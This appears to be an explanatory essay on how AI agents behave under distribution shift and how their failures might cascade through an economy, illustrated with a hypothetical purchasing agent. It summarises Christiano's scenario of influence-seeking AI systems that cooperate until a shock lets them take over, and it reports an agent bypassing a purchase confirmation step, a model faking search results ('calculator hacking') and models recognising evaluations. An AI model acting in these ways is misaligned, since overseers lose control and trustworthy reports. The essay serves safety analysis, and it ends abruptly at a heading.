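# How AI agents behave in unfamiliar situations, and how their failures could spread through an economy

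## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as ordering goods, paying invoices or writing code, with little human involvement. Companies have begun to give agents work that employees used to do. Some researchers worry that once a large part of an economy runs on agents, they will sooner or later meet conditions unlike anything in their training or testing, and nobody can tell in advance how they will act. They fear that if many agents act badly at the same moment, or if one agent's mistake causes another to fail, the damage could spread far beyond the firm where it began. People who no longer do the work themselves might then be slow to take it back.

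### Agents and the situations they learn from

Definitions of "agent" differ considerably. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a scale on which an inventory system that adjusts its main objective to immediate conditions ranks near the bottom. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, has stricter criteria. A system must do most of its tasks independently, though it may turn to its principal (the person or firm it acts for) on critical decisions. It must also break broad objectives into subgoals, plan over time, and use software tools to change things in the world, whereas a chatbot would only converse. The index also requires generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as the ability to operate across different contexts and tasks. Generality matters for the risk because an agent that does more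 kinds of work can encounter more kinds of situations, and its developers will have tested a smaller share of them.

A hypothetical wholesaler sells food to restaurants and small shops. Its purchasing agent reads stock levels and sales forecasts, collects quotes, negotiates price and delivery, places orders and schedules payments. It deals mostly with other agents. Suppliers use agents to quote prices and allot scarce stock, and the wholesaler's bank uses one to monitor the firm's orders and payments and adjust its credit limit. A manager approves unusually large orders and otherwise reads a weekly summary. Real agents already buy things, sometimes badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase and bypassed the step where the user confirms it.

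A system's training distribution is the range of situations it met in training and how often it met each one. For the purchasing agent, it might include years of ordinary weeks and a few strikes, but no week in which three main suppliers closed at once. Such a week would be out of distribution, meaning absent from training or very rare in it. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a system meets in use and those its developers trained or tested it on.

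*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard formal treatment of shift. If *x* is what the system observes and *y* is the outcome it has to get right, dataset shift occurs whenever the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) differs between training and use. The joint distribution can be written as P(*x*) times P(*y* given *x*) or as P(*y*) times P(*x* given *y*), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

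**Changed inputs**, or covariate shift, means that the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes while the relationship between inputs and outputs, P(*y* given *x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not.

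**Changed frequencies of outcomes.** Here P(*y*) changes while P(*x* given *y*) stays the same. Researchers call this label shift or prior probability shift. *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used in an inbox where only 10% is spam. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a phrase appears in 80% of spam and 10% of honest mail. Among 100 training messages, 40 spam messages and 5 honest ones contain the phrase, so 89% of the messages with the phrase are spam. Among 100 messages in the real inbox, the counts are 8 and 9, so only 47% are spam. The filter still relies on the training frequencies, so it will throw away honest mail. When an outcome becomes more common, the model instead predicts it too rarely. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) describes a classifier that is trained before an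 epidemic and then underestimates the number of sick people.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same observation now goes with a different outcome. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that counts the vehicles in each lane. After traffic patterns change, the same count can lead to very different conditions at the junction over the next few minutes.

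The meaning of the phrase also changed in the spam case, but spam itself still looked the same. Anyone who knows the new proportion of spam can therefore correct the filter by arithmetic, and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) offers a way to estimate such proportions using an existing predictor. Concept shift can't be corrected this way, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it the hardest of the three. They set aside cases where both factors change at once, partly because these are rarer and partly because they considered them impossible to solve. A serious economic shock is plausibly one of these cases.

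The purchasing agent could meet all of these. A hospital chain might sign up and order in quantities the agent has never handled. Late deliveries might rise from one in fifty to one in five, with the same warning signs as before. Or a supplier might send an unusually low quote, identical to those that meant surplus stock in every training record, but this time because it is short of cash and will never deliver. The bank's agent also has a problem familiar from credit scoring. Applicants whom an earlier model turned down never received loans, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid, and the training data are thinnest on applicants like them.

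These definitions were developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies them to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many current agents run. They fit less well there, because an agent's actions change what it observes next and almost no one has a usable inventory of everything a large model was trained on. Whether a situation is out of distribution is therefore often a judgement call.

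### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces many reliability risks to the difficulty of predicting and monitoring what AI systems do, and says this is particularly hard for agents in complex environments. But "unpredictable" can refer to several quite different problems. Suppose a drought ruins the sunflower harvest and the price of cooking oil doubles within a week.

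The purchasing agent may simply be **wrong**. It treats the jump as a blip, stops ordering, and the wholesaler runs out.

An agent may be **inconsistent between runs**. Given the same data twice, it might buy six weeks' stock the first time and nothing the second. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task repeatedly, taking the success rate *p*, and computing (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the score measures consistency rather than correctness.

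The agent may be **competent at the wrong goal**, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In every training record, low purchase costs and well-stocked shelves went together, and the agent learned to pursue low cost. During the shortage it negotiates as well as before and finds bargains, but all of them are oil close to its use-by date.

Or the agent's action may be **correct but unforeseen**. The agent switches early to rapeseed oil from a firm nobody at the wholesaler had heard of, at a price that would have delighted the manager. This is harmless for the wholesaler, but a good decision by one agent can be a distribution shift for the agents around it. The regular suppliers' agents see an old customer suddenly stop buying, and the bank's agent sees a large payment to an unfamiliar firm.

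An average success rate does not show most of this. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A manager can give a person the tasks an agent is known to fail, but if the failures are random, she cannot tell which tasks to pass on. They use "predictability" more narrowly than usual, to mean that an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For example, it completes about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. An agent with that property could stop and call the manager when the oil price doubles, while one without it would carry on.

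### Correlated failure and cascade

A correlated failure occurs when several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, typically because they share a cause. Suppose ten wholesalers each use an agent that fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten agents fail on a given day is one in 10²⁰. But suppose the agents all run on the same model and have a single weakness, which is that they read a case of twelve bottles as one bottle when a supplier's price list arrives in a certain layout. If that layout reaches all of them on one day in a hundred, all ten fail on that day. Each agent's individual record is the same in both cases, so inspecting the agents one at a time would not show whether their failures were correlated.

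In a cascade, one failure raises the chance of the next. Suppose a single wholesaler's agent misreads the list and orders 1,200 cases instead of 1,200 bottles. The supplier's agent treats the order as real demand, raises prices and holds back stock from other customers. The bank's agent detects the wholesaler's outgoing commitments and cuts its credit limit, and the wholesaler then misses a payment to a dairy that had no part in the order. Failures can spread this way between agents that do business with one another, even if they don't share a model, a developer or a weakness. The branching ratio is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Cascades tend to die out when the ratio is below one and can grow when it is above one.

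Failures cluster in time in both cascades and common-cause failures, so their dates won't show which process was at work. A better test is whether the other agents would still have failed if someone had switched off the first one to fail. They would have in a purely common-cause failure, but not in a pure cascade. The two can also combine, as when a common cause starts many small cascades at once. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises developers to assess possible cascading failures as one step in reviewing where and how an organisation deploys an AI system.

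### Christiano's account of 2019

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what their makers intend), published *What failure looks like* on the AI Alignment Forum. It is an early full statement of the argument, although Christiano added that none of its concerns were novel. The first half of the post describes a slow decline, in which AI systems pursue whatever people can easily measure and society gradually loses its grip on the things it cannot. The second half ends in a sudden breakdown. By that stage automated systems do so much that society could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", and Christiano expected the break to come at a moment of weakness such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack:

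> "A few automated systems go off the rails in response to some local shock."

Their failures make the disturbance larger, and then, in his words, "more and more automated systems move further from their training distribution and start failing". He thought frightened people would probably make matters worse, since human institutions also work badly in conditions they were not built for.

In this passage, distribution shift links one failure to the next. A system can fail because the failures around it have made its surroundings unfamiliar, even if it never receives a bad order or a bounced payment from a system that has already failed. A cascade can therefore spread by many more routes than the wholesaler's list of trading partners would suggest, though the post does not estimate how strong any of those routes are.

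Christiano's version also gives the systems a motive. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence for itself would perform well too, because good performance is how a system gets more responsibility. Such systems would behave well only while people could still correct them. He set out the mechanism more fully in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). As long as a takeover is bound to fail, every system has reason to cooperate. A shock such as a war then weakens human control, and a few systems act. The expectation that rebellion will work spreads from system to system, and others join, much as in a human revolt or coup. Christiano described his conclusions in the talk as somewhat speculative, plausible at the level of tens of percent.

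The argument about failing agents does not assume that they want anything. A purchasing agent that misreads a price list will still send its order. In a comment under Christiano's post, avturchin made a similar point, that machine-learning systems tend to fail at random on odd inputs, or slowly by over-optimising some measure of performance, and that they may interact unpredictably. Christiano granted in the 2023 talk that plain breakdown can be deadly where people depend heavily enough on the systems that fail. He said that if every car failed, that might already be enough to kill everyone, and he did not regard this as a striking claim.

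Without the motive, the argument assumes less about what AI systems want but much more about how the economy fits together. In Christiano's story, the motive explains why so many systems turn at the same time. It also explains why people cannot put things right afterwards, because powerful systems remain that do not want to be removed. He named this as the key difference from an ordinary accident. A purchasing agent that is merely broken does not resist when the manager switches it off. Without influence-seekers, the timing must come from shared weaknesses, shared conditions or spread through trade, and the lasting harm must come from dependence, for instance because nobody at the wholesaler remembers how to buy oil.

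### The six premises

Stated without the motive, the argument has six premises.

1. **Agents will meet untested situations.** The wholesaler's agent will eventually face a shortage, a new kind of customer or a failing supplier that has no counterpart in its training or its tests. For this to be false, developers would have to anticipate nearly everything an economy can produce, or firms would have to keep agents to narrow and stable work.

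2. **Training does not fix how they behave there.** Many different models can fit the same training data and pass the same tests, yet act differently elsewhere, a condition known as underspecification. The premise does not claim that agents always do badly in new situations. Often they cope. It claims that success in familiar weeks is weak evidence about the strange one.

3. **Many will fail together.** If rival wholesalers use agents with the same underlying model, or if one shock reaches all of them, their mistakes may coincide and point the same way. Real variety among agents, or among the conditions they face, would weaken this.

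4. **Failures will pass between economic roles.** A buyer's error becomes a supplier's misjudged demand, then a lender's cut in credit. The premise fails if the agents on the receiving end check what reaches them, or if the firms have too little to do with one another for an error to matter.

5. **Buffers will not stop them.** A buffer is stock, money, time or spare capacity that absorbs a failure before it reaches others. Three weeks of oil in the warehouse make a bad order an annoyance. The trouble comes if firms have trimmed their reserves because the agents usually perform so well, or if agents act faster than anyone can bring the reserves into play.

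6. **Recovery will be slow or impossible.** A fallback consists of the people or simpler systems that take over when an automated system stops or fails. The wholesaler could go back to telephones and spreadsheets if it still has staff who know the suppliers, and if the suppliers still have someone to answer the telephone. How far real firms have already come to rely on agents is an empirical matter.

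The argument depends on some premises more than others. Common failure and spread can partly substitute for each other, because enough simultaneous errors could drain the buffers without a cascade, and a strong cascade needs only one error to start it. Neither weak buffers nor slow recovery has a substitute. If the wholesaler's reserves hold, the disruption lasts an afternoon, and if staff can step in quickly, it is limited to an expensive week.

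Multiplying the premises' probabilities would probably understate the chance that all of them are true. Six premises at 80% each give about 26%, but that calculation assumes they are independent. They probably are not, since the drought that confuses the agents also empties the warehouses and worries the banks. It is also possible to overstate the chance, because "fail", "spread" and "slow" come in degrees. The conclusion can mean anything from a bad month in the food trade to the unrecoverable collapse that Christiano described, and evidence for the first may do very little to support the second.

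## Why training and testing leave behaviour in new situations open

The second of the six premises, that training does not fix how an agent behaves in situations it has not met, follows partly from arithmetic. An agent's error rate is an average over situations, and it depends on how often each situation comes up. Let P(*s*) be the share of training cases that belong to situation *s*, Q(*s*) the share in use, and *e*(*s*) the proportion of such cases in which the agent decides wrongly. Writing Σ for the sum over all situations:

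training error = Σ P(*s*) × *e*(*s*)

error in use = Σ Q(*s*) × *e*(*s*)

Now suppose that no situation is more than *B* times as frequent in use as in training, so that Q(*s*) ≤ *B* × P(*s*) for every *s*. Putting *B* × P(*s*) in place of Q(*s*) can only make the second sum larger. *B* then comes out as a common factor, and what remains is the training error:

error in use ≤ *B* × training error

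If the training error is 1% and the largest ratio is 20, the error in use is at most 20%.

An agent can reach that worst-case limit. Suppose strikes make up 1% of the purchasing agent's training cases, and the agent gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Its training error is 1%. In a bad year strikes make up 20% of cases, and the error rises to 20%. An agent that got 1% of cases wrong in every kind of situation would still have an error of 1% in the bad year. Both agents have the same training error, so the manager can't use it to tell which one she has bought.

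Training error sets no limit on how badly an agent handles a situation absent from training. P(*s*) is zero, so the ratio is infinite, and the situation adds nothing to the training error. Two agents can have the same training error even if, in the week when three suppliers close, one would get everything right and the other everything wrong. Rare situations still cannot add much to the average error. If 5% of cases in use are of kinds absent from training, they add at most five percentage points to the error rate. But even a small increase in the error rate can be expensive, because one mistaken order can cost more than a year of small ones.

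The derivation assumes that *e*(*s*) stays the same between training and use. This fails under concept shift, for example when a quote that used to signal a bargain comes to signal a supplier in trouble. The derivation also assumes that the training error is a true average over the whole training distribution. An agent may score much better than that average on the records it learned from, because it could have memorised them. Developers therefore estimate the average on held-out data, meaning records they set aside before training.

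A developer who knows the ratios can do better than the bound through importance weighting, which counts each training case in proportion to how much more common its kind will be in use than in training. Each strike would then count as twenty cases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted, but notes that much of its theory assumes that the ratios either have an upper limit or are known exactly. The paper studies how to estimate ratios that have no upper limit. Weighting can't help with a situation that never occurred in training, because there is no case to weight.

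### Underspecification

Developers don't know how an agent will behave in a situation it has not seen. Experiments with image classifiers showed that training on good data does not reliably produce the same sensible behaviour in unseen situations, so the problem is not just that developers lack a proof.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares underspecification to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. A problem is underspecified when many models fit the same data and tests equally well. Similarly, 3 and 7 satisfy *x* + *y* = 10 as well as 5 and 5 do, so the pair a procedure returns depends on something other than the equation. In machine learning, that something can be as trivial as the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training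 data.

Their main demonstration used 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that had the same design and training data and differed only in the seed. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points, roughly twenty times as large. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary test did not reliably do better on the pixelated one. Accuracy on one kind of corrupted image also did not predict accuracy on another well.

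The fall in average accuracy is the familiar problem of distribution shift, while the wider spread comes from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data contain a misleading pattern. In one such case, which they cite from earlier work, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. Every model that fits such data well will use the ink, so all of them will fail in the same way when the ink is missing. With underspecification, the data don't determine which patterns a model relies on, so models from the same process fail in different ways.

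The effect also appeared in medical models intended for real use. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the last training stage. When they compared two of the versions, the risk estimates were nearly identical on images from the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly on images from a fifth type. A clinic that had bought either version would have had no reason to suspect that its behaviour on the new camera depended on the random start.

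The purchasing agent could have the same problem. Suppose its developer trains two copies with different random seeds, and both make the right decision in 99% of held-out cases. In the training records, reliable suppliers had steady prices and also delivered on time. One copy has learned to rate suppliers by how steady their prices are, and the other by whether they deliver on time. Then a supplier changes hands, keeps its prices steady and starts delivering late. The first copy keeps ordering from it, while the second switches to another supplier. The developer could not have told from the held-out cases which copy to sell, and the wholesaler sees only the one it buys.

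### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In the examples so far a model gives a wrong answer, but an agent can also skilfully carry out a long series of actions towards something nobody wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward, to train agents on CoinRun. In this arcade game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

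In training, the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. The levels otherwise varied a great deal, so the agents had to become good at running and jumping in general rather than memorise moves. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents had mostly learned to go right.

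The coin still had some influence on the agents, which missed it somewhat less often than the researchers calculated they would if it were invisible. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents pursue it far more reliably, and more randomisation brought further improvement.

In another of their experiments, the researchers trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted "yellow things" and "lines" equally well, so neither choice is obviously right, and the preference for colour came from the learning algorithm.

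*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any kind of learning system. As with underspecification, it starts from two settings of a model's parameters that both do well in training but behave differently in a new situation. In the new situation, the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour must also be inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with another goal that also fitted its behaviour in training. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything. An agent that gets stuck in a corner fails to generalise, but it does not count as pursuing the wrong goal.

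One example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Researchers showed it ten worked dialogues in which the model asks the user for the unknown values in a sum such as *j* + *o* − 6, then evaluates it. All ten sums had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns well. But given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was before answering. It had learned to ask at least one question first, a rule consistent with all ten examples.

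In another example, training and use were not clearly separated. An agent in a simple simulated world earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more. Once it became good at chopping, it created a new situation for itself by stripping the world of trees, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to chop less.

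A purchasing agent could do something similar to its suppliers. Driving a harder bargain saves money every month, until two small dairies stop selling and the agent faces a market with fewer sellers than any in its records. The CoinRun experiment also suggests a remedy for the agent that learned to pursue low cost when the wholesaler wanted well-stocked shelves. The developer could add a few training cases in which cheap purchases led to waste. But Langosco and colleagues knew which two things to separate because they had put the coin next to the wall themselves. A developer with ten years of purchasing records would have to notice that low cost and full shelves always occurred together, and find every other such pair that might later matter.

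### Evidence from newer language models

These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used systems that are now old. Work from 2026 on language models supports the same general picture, but none of it separates the causes as clearly.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models that had had safety training. When the models built each answer by always choosing the word they rated most likely to come next, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests, and Phi-4 with 1.0%. The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to every request. Llama produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, Qwen to 64% and Phi-4 to 27%. The three models' scores on the first test were within a percentage point of one another, and so gave little indication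 of how much the models would differ on the second. Unlike the 50 image classifiers, these models differ in design and training data, so underspecification alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

An unintended behaviour also appeared in a widely used product, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), describes this behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers class this as reward hacking, in which a system gets reward in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking usually means that training rewarded the wrong behaviour,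 whereas goal misgeneralisation can happen even when every reward was correct. Users would have trouble telling the two apart, because in both cases the model appears to pursue the wrong goal competently. Showing that a large language model has misgeneralised a goal would take fairly detailed knowledge of what its training rewarded, which outsiders rarely have.

### What a clean test record is worth

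If training leaves behaviour open, the natural response is to test the agent before trusting it. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so the developer can rule out high rates. To find the limit at 95% confidence, set the probability of a clean run to 5%:

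(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 3.0, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any failure rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

An agent that passes 10,000 tests in a row could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million decisions. Ruling out a rate above one per million would take three million passes in a row. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 100 times with different names and amounts, the results may be little more informative than 100 tests, and the failure rate could then be as high as about 3%.

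All of this assumes that cases in use resemble the tests. Suppose that 0.1% of the purchasing agent's decisions concern kinds of situations that no tester thought of, and that it fails in 30% of them. That adds 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003, or another 300 failures per million decisions, for a possible total of about 600. After a million clean tests of the same sort, the familiar cases could account for at most about 3 failures per million, but the new ones would still add 300.

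The 0.1% and the 30% are invented, and no amount of ordinary testing would reveal the real values. The extra failures could range from zero, if the agent handled every new case well, to 1,000 per million decisions, if it failed in all of them. At a rate of 600 per million, a wholesaler whose agent makes 500 decisions a day would see a failure every three or four days on average, and most of those might be trivial. But failures in new kinds of situation will cluster when such situations arise, so the average is a poor guide to the weeks when that happens.

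Tests also go out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that text on the web changes a lot over time, and argues that the assumption that training, testing and use all draw on the same distribution does not hold for language models. Recent test results predicted a model's later performance better than scores pooled over a long period, and accounting for time led to better choices among models. A wholesaler comparing two agents would do well to give last month's results more weight than last year's, though neither set will cover new conditions such as a drought that starts next month.

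### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Testers can learn more from a test if they measure how close each case came to failing, as well as whether it failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to forecast rare failures. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each query has some probability, often tiny, of producing a given bad behaviour. The researchers estimate that probability for each query in a small test set. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the worst query would be to produce the bad behaviour in a much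 larger set of queries.

The method worked fairly well where Jones and colleagues could check it. In experiments on instructions for making dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer might do the same with the purchasing agent by recording the probability of a ruinous order in each test case, even if no such order occurred. However, the researchers drew both sets of queries from the same distribution. They say they did not study shifts between testing and use, and they mention adaptive adversaries and new uses as ways the forecasts could fail.

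Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested what happens when the small set misses a rare kind of input. They applied the method to real user prompts labelled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The general reason is that no forecaster who sees only common inputs can succeed, whatever the method, if the way a model handles those inputs carries little information about how it handles rare ones.

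To address this, they fine-tuned models to make the straight-line forecast accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error on new cases by a factor of about 60. The technique is promising, but the training still needs a large set of inputs that includes some of the rare ones.

Angell and colleagues deliberately made failures more common. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily, sampled from the altered version, and then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This is the same importance weighting as in the earlier case, applied to answers instead of situations. The method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It measures how a model will respond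 to a known query, but doesn't predict which queries the model will receive.

Past use is the most realistic source of test conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write its own. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, these replays predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the replays could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

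For GPT-5.4, the replays did about as well overall as simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, largely because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was for calculator hacking, where the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They think much of this can be fixed, but that tool use is a harder problem because the results of a tool call depend on the state of the outside world. Most of an agent's work consists of tool calls. Replaying the purchasing agent's work, for example, would mean inventing suppliers' replies to offers that the old agent never made.

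Tests are still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears is a little under 10%.

### Models that can recognise a test

A model may also be able to tell tests apart from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or as real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

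That experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked. Separately, a monitor read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while working. In tests for scheming and reward hacking, 1.2% to 26.8% of samples contained an explicit statement that the model was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about the oversight process more generally appeared in 62% to 76% of those test samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

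A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. Williams and colleagues report that such reasoning was judged to have affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in the replays, but their study is much stronger evidence that models recognise tests than that they change their behaviour as a result. Such a change would matter because of the frequency-ratio bound. If a model can tell tests from use, "a situation with no signs of a test" is itself a kind of situation, nearly absent from the tests and extremely common in use. The ratio *B* becomes enormous, and good test results put almost no limit on errors in use. This could happen without any deceit if, for example, an agent double-checked every order in tests because exam-like tasks in its training rewarded double-checking, but skipped the check in everyday work.

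More realistic tests reduce the problem. In the replays, all three measures of recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. For OpenAI's own coding agents, the researchers built a simulator that imitates the results of tool calls, with access to a matching copy of the code and records of earlier calls. Another model had to pick the real work record out of a pair. At first it mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time, but this rose to 49.5% when the simulator had all the added information, about the rate expected from guessing. The wholesaler's developer would find this method harder to copy, because a market of suppliers can't be restored to an earlier state the way a codebase can.

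### The objection that large models have seen nearly everything

Many people who work with current models would say that this argument is out of date. The classifiers and game-playing agents of 2020 to 2022 learned from narrow data, whereas a large language model first learns to predict a vast range of text, a stage called pretraining. That text covers droughts, strikes, bankruptcies and price spikes in great detail, so little that a food wholesaler could face falls outside it. Larger models also generally cope better with unfamiliar inputs, so any remaining gap should shrink.

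Good evidence supports part of this, including some of D'Amour and colleagues' own results. They also tested a larger image model first trained on about 300 million images. It scored 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for ResNet-50, and 52.0% on photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, against 25.9%. The OpenAI replays provide similar evidence. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error of their forecasts grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, so two years of change in what people ask had a fairly modest effect. They warn, though, that their results don't show robustness to sudden jumps in what models can do.

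A situation's presence in the training data guarantees nothing about the model's performance unless it appears there reasonably often. Suppose a certain kind of shortage makes up one in a million training cases and one in a hundred cases during a crisis. The bound multiplies the training error by the ratio of these frequencies, which is 10,000. With a training error of 1%, it allows an error rate in use of 10,000%, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 100%. But the bound is also very pessimistic, because it treats each situation as unrelated to every other. A model that has learned about wheat shortages will probably apply some of what it learned to oil shortages. Only measurement can show how often current agents cope.

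How much carries over depends on what the model learned, which underspecification leaves open. D'Amour and colleagues also found this with the large image model, when they trained 30 versions from the same pretrained starting point and varied only the final stage. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with heavily altered contrast. Pretraining had raised average accuracy a great deal without making the versions behave alike. The study is from 2020, and language models have grown enormously since, so we can't tell from it how large the effect is today.

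Pretraining also gives a model more text about situations than practice acting in them, so a situation it has read about extensively can still require a decision that is new to it. A model may have read a thousand accounts of food shortages without ever having to decide whether a particular firm, given its cash and suppliers, should buy six weeks of oil at double the price. Its habits in making such decisions come largely from later, narrower training, in which developers reward particular kinds of behaviour on particular tasks.

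Making a model larger may help least when it has learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that rates the results. Better predictions should reduce incompetence, but they can make matters worse if the ratings are systematically wrong, because the agent then plans more skilfully for the wrong outcome. A larger model running the wholesaler's purchasing would probably understand the shortage better than a small one, but if it had learned to pursue low cost, it would also be better at finding oil close to its use-by date.

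## How current AI agents behave in unfamiliar situations

The best AI agents became much better at unfamiliar tasks during 2026. The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed so that nothing an agent has read will give it the answer. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that people can solve all of the games, and that the score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best system scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% when different software connected it to the games.

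About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the software that produced the higher scores, Astra beat that standard on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The strongest agents tended either to miss how a game worked or, once they had worked it out, to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected agents to still need more trial and error than people even after they could solve the games. If purchasing agents behave like the strongest agents did here, a manager may not see a run of slightly poor decisions that would warn them the agent has misread the market.

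These results are evidence against the idea that novelty alone makes current agents fail. But the premise at issue is only that good results in familiar weeks are weak evidence of how an agent will perform in a strange one. The games are also an unusually easy kind of novelty. ARC Prize describes them as tightly bounded, with fixed goals and deterministic rules, and says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. When the same action always has the same effect, an agent can learn a lot from a few experiments. A purchasing agent has to spend real money to try an unknown supplier, and the supplier may behave differently the next week.

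### The same model in different software

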